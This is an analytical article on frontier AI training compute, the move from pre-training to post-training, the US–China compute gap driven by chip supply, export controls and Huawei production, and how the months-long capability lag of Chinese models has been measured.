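Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. The estimate is rough because it is based on limited data and varies from one test to another.

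That explains how OpenAI could use a smaller run, but it could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. So GPT-5's small final run is poor evidence that OpenAI had no use for more compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

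Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it within eight months. After that, any large increase in post-training compute would also greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said that several things could prove it wrong, including a shortage of good pre-training data or of the practice environments in which models do reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the prediction remains untested because there is no estimate of their training compute.

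### From pre-training to post-training

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with spending on pre-training. It later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together devoted 67% of their compute to pre-training and about 5% to post-training in early 2024, and projected that those shares would be 7% and 55% in late 2026. These are an outside firm's estimates, reported second-hand from an article about the American lead over China by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI.

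The shares also cover more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, so if both estimates are roughly right, the 67% must include a good deal of experimental pre-training. The shares add up to less than 100%, and the remainder, 28% in early 2024 and 38% in late 2026, presumably includes serving users.

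Pre-training compute can grow even as its share of total compute falls. If the two companies' combined compute tripled every year, it would have grown about 17-fold between early 2024 and late 2026. Using SemiAnalysis's shares, pre-training compute would then have nearly doubled, and post-training compute would have grown almost 200-fold. That would fit Amodei's point that companies reinvest what better methods save them.

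Post-training with reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, because generating many attempts at each task leaves more of a chip's capacity unused. In a model of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical peak speed during pre-training but only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, so FLOP counts understate how many chips reinforcement learning needs.

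### Several releases from one base model

The word "generation" fitted better when each flagship model began with a new pre-training run. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model (the pre-trained model that later training builds on). If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis also says that Google, xAI and Anthropic made significant gains from larger pre-training runs, and that OpenAI has since fixed its own problems with pre-training. A forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, speculates that Anthropic similarly reused a base model between Opus 4.0 and Opus 4.8.

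How fast demand for compute grows depends on what one counts. Suppose pre-training a base model takes 100 units of compute. The developer builds four releases, each directly from that base model, and gives each one ten times as much post-training compute as the one before.

| Release | New compute | Total with the base model | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 101 | |
| Second | 10 | 110 | 1.1x |
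| Third | 100 | 200 | 1.8x |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5x |

New compute grows tenfold with every release, but an analyst who includes the base model's compute each time will see almost no growth at first and conclude that scaling has stopped. By the fourth release, the totals with and without the base model are nearly equal.

A developer that already owns the base model needs only the new compute, which is small for the first few releases. A newcomer also has to find the other 100 units, unless it can start from someone else's model. Epoch AI notes that when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's.

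Compute per year avoids most of these problems. If the question is how much computing a developer needs to stay at the frontier, it doesn't matter how many releases share a base model or how large the final run is.

### Clusters

Developers have the hardware for runs far larger than any that outsiders have identified. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Epoch AI puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At a quarter of their peak speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about 16 days, and could complete the run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP that the fivefold trend implies for December 2026 in about five months. This shows that the trend could have continued, but it doesn't show that it did, because SpaceX rents out some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, and a data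 centre can also spend its time serving users or running experiments.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters as the probable main driver of growth in frontier training compute since 2018, along with longer runs and better chips. Longer runs matter to developers short of chips because they allow more computing on the same hardware. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, but expects lengthening them to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, which frontier runs should reach by about 2027. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and a third of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1.7x a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the computing power of the hardware in each run would have to grow fivefold a year to keep up the trend, instead of about 2.9-fold.

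### Budgets

Training has become more expensive even as chips have improved. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5x a year on its dashboard.

The most quoted AI spending figures cover more than training. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI during the year and still fall short of demand. But some of that money pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance, and many of the chips go to customers other than frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

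Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is better evidence because it allows a rough separation of training from serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's total compute spending rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. It estimates that spending on training, research and internal use (including staff working with Claude) rose nearly fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic also states that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It still devoted about two-thirds of its compute spending to research and development, which suggests that it considered the research necessary.

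That is an inference, since Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. The unmet demand may have slowed growth more than it drove customers away.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates suggest that total compute has grown roughly 6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the companies also pay for older chips, but they are close to the fivefold trend for training runs. The premise of rising demand therefore holds for a developer's total compute, and the leader's fivefold growth in the earlier worked example is reasonable, even if final training runs have grown more slowly.

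The assumption of fivefold annual growth may not stay reasonable for long. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports a memo in which OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. The memo, which OpenAI wrote to impress investors, gives a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. Even to reach that, capacity would need to grow only about 1.7x a year from 2025, though more efficient chips would add further computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is not the immediate obstacle, although the largest developers now plan projects that cost far more than their current profits. But the world's supply of new AI computing power is growing 2.5x a year, and a developer can outgrow it only by taking a larger share. If the leaders' growth slows towards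 that rate, a follower could keep pace with less than a fivefold annual increase.

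## How large is the compute gap, and will it keep widening?

China's supply of AI compute is roughly doubling each year, while the world's supply of new AI compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates hold, the gap will keep widening, though more slowly than comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia suggest. Known Chinese training runs have used from a quarter to less than a hundredth of the compute used to train leading American models, depending on the comparison.

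### Individual models

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of three Chinese flagship models. The last two columns compare them with Grok 4, the largest American run with a public estimate, and with GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used | GPT-5 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 147 times as much | 19 times |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 33 times | 4 times |
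| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 119 times | 16 times |

The Qwen3-Max estimate is speculative, as are those for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Even so, all three Chinese models used less compute than GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

There appears to be no public estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese training runs have grown as fast as American ones since then. The three older estimates don't give a usable growth rate either. Alibaba used over four times as much compute for Qwen3-Max as DeepSeek had used for V3 nine months earlier, but Moonshot, which develops Kimi, used only about a quarter more than DeepSeek for a model released after Qwen3-Max.

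A data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of what Chinese developers could do. Huawei has installed many of its latest chips there. According to a November 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, Epoch AI puts the site at around 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, or the equivalent of roughly 105,000 H100s. If its chips ran at the same share of peak speed that the earlier calculation assumed for Colossus 2, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about seven and a half months. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which the fivefold trend implies for December 2026, would take it about six years. This fits Harithas's threshold version of the argument, in which a follower can match the leading runs until those runs outgrow its largest clusters.

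But Chinese companies can use more compute than Horinger provides. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents that came online between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and nearby Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. That is nearly seven times Horinger's capacity, though it is spread over several buildings and perhaps several tenants. A developer can also shift chips from serving users to training. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and people familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times that the company was prioritizing training.

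### National totals

Analysts usually measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents, the combined arithmetic speed of all its chips divided by the speed of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that this measure omits memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. In April 2026, the newsletter estimated that China's imported, smuggled, domestic and rented chips totaled about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate the next day, based on how much compute Chinese AI workloads needed, was also about 2.8 million. This agreement only mildly supports the figure, because ChinaTalk acknowledges that the second method involves a lot of guessing.

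The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has a higher and later estimate. It put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, growth of 1.9x, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study from October 2026. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur also expect growth of 1.9x for 2026. Their average for 2025 to 2030 is 1.5x a year, so they expect growth to slow.

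IFP estimated that US companies would produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, according to June testimony on the Hudson Institute website. The B300 is a 2025 Nvidia chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this is about 17 million H100-equivalents. If American production had also grown 2.5-fold in every earlier year, the total made by the end of 2026 would be about 29 million. China would then have access to roughly 15% of the world's AI compute, the same share that the AI Futures Project expected it to hold through 2027.

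If China's total grows 1.9-fold in 2027 and the world's grows 2.5-fold, that share falls to about 12%. The gap between China and everyone else would widen by about a third in a year, much as in the earlier example, where the leader grew fourfold and the follower threefold. This is a rough calculation from sources that use different methods. If the world's supply grew only twofold, the gap would barely widen.

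*China's AI runs on American chips*, from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a much larger ratio, saying that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ServerNews gives the same figure but applies it only to compute for training AI. The figure may be right for training, but it can't be right for total stock, because 16 times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million, far more than American companies appear to have made.

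Under the lag formula, if the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the follower's grows 1.9-fold, and both gain threefold in efficiency, the follower loses about a month and a half each year, before any copying. If a leading developer's compute grows fivefold a year, a rival whose compute grows only as fast as China's total would lose a little over four months a year. A Chinese developer could grow its compute faster than that total by taking a larger share of the country's chips.

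### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese developers get compute by importing chips legally, buying domestic chips, buying smuggled chips, and renting remote access to chips in other countries. No source gives a complete late-2026 breakdown. According to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling. If these shares apply to IFP's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies rent about 1 million and have about 900,000 smuggled ones, which leaves about 2.6 million for legal imports and domestic chips together.

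Other estimates give different shares, partly because they divide by different totals.

| Estimate | Date | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Share rented | Share smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 | Not counted | About a third |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 | Over a third | Not given here |
| IFP | Late 2026 | 4.6 | Nearly a quarter | A fifth |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | Not given here | About a fifth | Not given here |

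The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its implied total of about 2 million appears to cover only chips that Chinese companies own. Adding rented chips would bring it close to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, so the two estimates are closer than their shares suggest. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), King calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's compute. An addition of 60% would be a little over a third of the new total, about the same as ChinaTalk's share in April.

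**Smuggled chips** are the hardest to count. The lower end of Epoch AI's range is close to the number documented in indictments and press investigations, and much smuggling goes undetected. Mismatched trade records are another clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Individual cases show the smuggling routes but are little help in estimating the volume. The nonprofit C4ADS traced just $13.4 million of advanced Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

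**Rented chips** make up a larger share of China's frontier training compute than of its total compute, because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips and calls the numbers illustrative. Renting was also the fastest-growing source of compute. IFP expected it to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which is over two-fifths of all the growth in its forecast. IFP made this forecast before the rule of 19 November. If rentals stayed flat, China's total compute would grow about 1.5-fold in 2027 instead of 1.9-fold.

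Legal imports used to be China's main source of AI chips. About a million Nvidia chips entered the country legally in 2024, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). But many of the Nvidia chips were H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. The H200, a chip of the same family without those limits, has over six times the processing power.

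One forecast from early 2026 was that legal imports would remain Chinese companies' largest source of new compute. It put their acquisitions for the year at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, or 800,000 H100-equivalents, not counting rented capacity. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and about 25% Huawei chips. But American officials said in July that H200 shipments so far had been "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*.

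**Domestic chips** have relied partly on foreign manufacturing. TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Huawei through a Chinese front company, in breach of the controls. Heim estimates in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that they are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Huawei could assemble Ascend chips from this stock for some time, so its past sales overstate what Chinese factories could make on their own.

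### What limits domestic production

The first limit on China's chip production is access to chipmaking tools. Printing the most advanced chips requires ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the United States has worked to keep out of China since 2018. Without them, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still makes AI chips on a 7-nanometre process. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's CFR analysis comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's, notes that Nvidia's last chip on that process was the A100, released in 2020.

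Older tools also waste more silicon. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. At those rates, TSMC gets at least 1.8 times as many usable chips from each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes them.

SMIC's capacity is growing, but estimates differ on how fast. *China aims to triple AI chip output* (Tomás, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC intended to double its 7-nanometre output in 2026 and that three new factories would make chips for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's total advanced capacity would grow by only a third each year, from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, though it called this forecast conservative. The Hindustan Times article from December 2026 still describes the expansion as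 slow, which suggests that the lower estimate was closer.

Even so, processor dies may not be the main problem. In SemiAnalysis's baseline, Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, so it could make many more dies by taking a larger share of SMIC's capacity. If SMIC made nothing else on its advanced lines, it could supply tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. Huawei puts two dies in each Ascend 910C, which on paper has about three-quarters of an H100's speed. Twenty million dies would therefore equal about 7.6 million H100s, less than half of estimated American production in 2026. That is a generous upper limit, since SMIC has other customers and each chip also needs memory.

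Memory is probably the tightest limit currently. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Without enough HBM, the processor would be idle most of the time. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled a lot of it. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the memory for the rest.

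The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean manufacturers first shipped in 2022. But only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Usable output could rise quickly if the process improved, since a yield of three-fifths would triple the amount from the same factory. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, also names memory and lithography equipment as the hardest bottlenecks.

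### Huawei's chips in use

The performance gap per chip depends on the measure. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B200 is about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C, according to Blablová and Rahman. On total processing performance, the measure McGuire uses, the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best at the end of 2025. Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied a 17-fold difference by the second half of 2027. Huawei's 950 series, planned for 2026, was slightly weaker than the 910C on this measure. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have had trouble making the 910C, and that TSMC may have supplied most or all of its dies.

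Huawei's roadmap originally scheduled the Ascend 960, its first chip to outperform the H200, for the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, the company said that a training version, the 960DT, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews. That would shorten the delay behind Nvidia by nine months, though the release date doesn't indicate how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei plans to release two new AI chips in 2027 and more in 2028 and 2029, but their published specifications still trail those of Nvidia's best chips.

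Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Those chips need fast connections because they must constantly exchange results while training a model. Blablová and Rahman put the network bandwidth of Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system at less than half that of Nvidia's NVLink. The newer Atlas 950 SuperPod connects 8,192 chips. On his most aggressive assumptions, McGuire projects that Huawei will have made under 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. Each Nvidia rack holds only 72 chips, so the totals are about 7 million chips for Huawei and 21 million for Nvidia. Most of the compute gap in his projection therefore comes from the power of each chip.

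Software is the last obstacle. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers have complained that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers convert their code. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Many developers used Huawei's chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for training.

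DeepSeek has been training V5, its next flagship model, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times. It is also moving its software libraries from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The training runs Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips, so a successful V5 would be much better evidence that Ascend chips can train a frontier model. It would not show that there are enough of them. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Even if each matched the 910C's rated performance, together they would provide as much computing power as about 570,000 H100s, less than two-fifths of Colossus 2's total.

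### Forecasts, and why they seem to conflict

Some forecasts have Huawei falling further behind Nvidia, while others have Chinese chipmakers taking over their home market. Both can be right.

McGuire gives a median case as well as the aggressive case behind CFR's 5%, 4% and 2%. The median case uses the high end of public estimates for 2025, and in it Huawei's output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027. Huawei planned to make 750,000 chips in 2026, which is halfway between his two assumptions for that chip model. IFP and Epoch AI also expect a small share. In the other group, UBS estimates that domestic companies supplied 40% of China's AI processors in 2025 and could supply nearly 90% in 2028, according to the Hindustan Times. Morgan Stanley starts from a similar share but expects a slower rise, according to The Business Times.

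| Forecast | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, aggressive | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, median | The same | Under 3% | Not given here | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | The same | Not given here | Under 4% | Perhaps 1% in 2028 without foreign memory |
| IFP | Chinese production as a share of American | 1–4% | 1–2% | Not given here |
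| UBS | Domestic share of China's AI processors | 40% | Not given here | Nearly 90% in 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | China's self-sufficiency in AI chips | 42% | Not given here | 70% by the end of the decade |

The first four rows compare Chinese chipmakers with American ones. The bank forecasts are of Chinese chipmakers' share of the Chinese market, which can rise simply because foreign companies sell less there.

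Suppose that in 2025 Chinese companies buy 100 units of computing power, 40 of them domestic, while the rest of the world buys 1,000. By 2028 domestic output has grown sixfold to 240 units and imports have fallen from 60 to 27, so domestic makers have 90% of the Chinese market. But if purchases elsewhere have grown 2.5-fold a year, they have reached about 15,600 units, which is 58 times China's total, up from 10 times in 2025. Domestic makers would also have had over 90% of the market if their output had stayed at 40 units and imports had fallen to 4.

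So a high market share is poor evidence that the gap is closing. It shows who controls the supply, which matters to Beijing for other reasons. Even so, IFP expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for years that China should stay dependent on American technology instead of developing its own. The argument is that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Chinese chipmakers money for research and their customers a reason to fix the chips' software. If so, a shortage would raise the follower's growth rate in the gap formula, which is the opposite of compounding.

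Sales figures partly support this. Huawei's share of China's AI processor market roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to a fifth. Technology executives in a June 2026 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese chips over the next twelve months, up from 30%. The Business Times also reports a government plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from local suppliers.

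Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to replace American chips and would do so whatever Washington allowed. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese leaders do not believe they can depend on technology from democratic countries. Beijing's behaviour fits this. Tomás notes that in the summer of 2025, soon after Washington eased its restrictions on the H20, Chinese authorities reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to pause purchases of the chip. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that Huang's own argument alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on Nvidia.

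The reply is strongest for hardware. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra orders don't produce extra chips when memory and tools are scarce. The argument for faster self-sufficiency is stronger for software, because programs improve when skilled customers have to use them. DeepSeek's move to CANN is the sort of work that companies with easy access to Nvidia had avoided. More revenue may also eventually help ease the shortages of memory and tools. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter restrictions could bring China's timetable forward but that "it is going to take a while".

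Banning chip exports to China increases demand for Chinese chips, while banning exports of chipmaking tools reduces the supply of those chips. The tool ban also increases demand for Chinese tools. A government could allow more chip sales to China and still restrict tools, or do the reverse, and the argument about self-sufficiency would lead to a different conclusion in each case.

### Lower spending and Beijing's own limits

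The gap is due to much higher spending by American companies as well as to export controls. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expects capital spending by China's leading technology companies to rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. The six largest American cloud companies plan to spend over $785 billion in 2026 and perhaps nearly $1 trillion in 2027. At those levels, the American companies would outspend the Chinese ones about five- or sixfold in 2026 and six- or sevenfold in 2027.

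McGuire reported a sevenfold difference at the end of 2025 and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that it would reach ninefold by 2027 because Chinese spending would stay largely flat. According to Moody's figures, Chinese spending instead more than doubled in 2026. Tencent's capital spending in the quarter to June was 176% higher than a year earlier, and Baidu's nearly tripled.

Analysts disagree about why Chinese companies spend less. McGuire's main explanation is that they can't get enough chips to fill large data centres. Moody's points to smaller revenues and weaker finances, which make the companies more dependent on debt. Both explanations are plausible, and Kyle Chan cited limited access to both compute and capital in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. The shortage of money is clearest among developers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the combined revenue of China's six leading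 AI companies is about 10% of that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without chip restrictions, they could not have bought as many chips as those two. Capital spending also excludes some of the compute that Chinese companies use, because renting foreign chips counts as an operating cost.

Beijing has also limited the supply. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, and exporters have been able to apply for licences since January 2026. China then in effect blocked the imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips, according to the Hindustan Times. McGuire had thought that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was either a negotiating tactic or a misjudgment of how few chips Chinese factories could make. After another year of refusals, a deliberate industrial policy looks more likely than a tactic. But Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing made official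 exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026 and tends to overlook smuggled chips.

The H200s could have made a large difference. McGuire considered a hypothetical in which Nvidia sold China 3 million in 2026. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so these chips would have added roughly two-thirds to IFP's estimate of China's total. He assumed that volume rather than taking it from an approved quota, and buying that many would have used much of the Chinese companies' budgets. Smaller numbers would still have mattered to a single developer. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. IFP estimated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build supercomputers that perform similarly to the best American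 ones but cost about 50% more.

Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage became too harmful. That could narrow part of the gap within months, whereas getting more memory and better chipmaking tools will probably take years.

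## Has the capability lag grown?

Chinese models have been months behind American ones for as long as anyone has measured the lag, but the lag has not grown steadily. On Epoch AI's index, it was about four months at the start of 2025, eight and a half at the start of 2026 and six in September 2026. Chinese models have done worse in comparisons since October, partly because the tests changed.

### The record on Epoch AI's index

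Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. American models had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index throughout that period. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model then available and found the last day on which the best American model had scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

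ECI scores have no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates other models' scores relative to those two. The estimates change as test results accumulate. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2, which came out two weeks later. In the September 2026 data, the same two models are 6.6 points apart. The best American score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 2.8-point revision equals more than two months of progress. A comparison over time should therefore take all its scores from one edition of the data.

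The table uses the September 2026 edition. For each date, the lag is the time since an American model first outscored the best Chinese model then available.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in ECI points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.7 | 15.6 |
| 1 January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 | o1 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 July 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (May version) | o3-pro | 5.5 | 6.4 |
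| 1 January 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 1 July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Fable 5 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The first lag is longer than Epoch AI's maximum because the table doesn't count close scores as ties. Qwen2-72B scored 0.9 points less than GPT-4, a difference well within the margin of error. Counting the two scores as a tie would cut the lag from almost 16 months to four, because the American frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4's release.

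The frontier has moved faster since late 2024, which makes the later rows more reliable. The lag more than doubled during 2025, then fell by about a third in the first eight months of 2026. The gap in points has also fluctuated. It was widest in January 2025, just after OpenAI introduced o1, but less than three weeks later DeepSeek's R1 reduced it to 3 points.

The gap also grew in points while shrinking in months, as in the invented example earlier. In July 2026 the best Chinese model was 8.9 points behind, almost twice as far as two years before, but its lag in months was less than half as long. American developers were improving their models more than twice as fast.

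The growth rates in the previous section implied that a Chinese developer would fall behind by 1.5 to just over 4 months each year, before any copying. The higher rate would have added about seven months to the lag between January 2025 and September 2026. The table shows an increase of 2.3 months, which is close to what the lower rate implies, but the record is too noisy to confirm that rate. The lag was 7.1 months on 15 July 2026 and fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kimi K3's score is also uncertain, and its 90% interval implies a lag of between 4.3 and 8.7 months on 1 September.

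### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, so that students get more credit for answering hard questions. CAISI treats models as students and individual test tasks as questions. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model's chance of success is

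$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, scored 1260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 99% of the time on an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. The same difference in ability thus produces a much smaller gap in scores on easy tests.

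(The ECI works on a similar principle, but Epoch AI fits it to models' overall scores on each test instead of their results on single tasks.)

In CAISI's results, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two evaluations used different tests. DeepSeek chose which ones to report, whereas CAISI says it committed to its set in advance. This prevents CAISI from picking tests by their results, but the measured gap still depends on its weighting, which treats five domains equally. Of the nine tests CAISI lists for V4 Pro, cyber security and abstract reasoning have one each, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Three mathematics competitions, where V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5, share a single domain.

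The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but pointed out that the gap had stayed roughly constant on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

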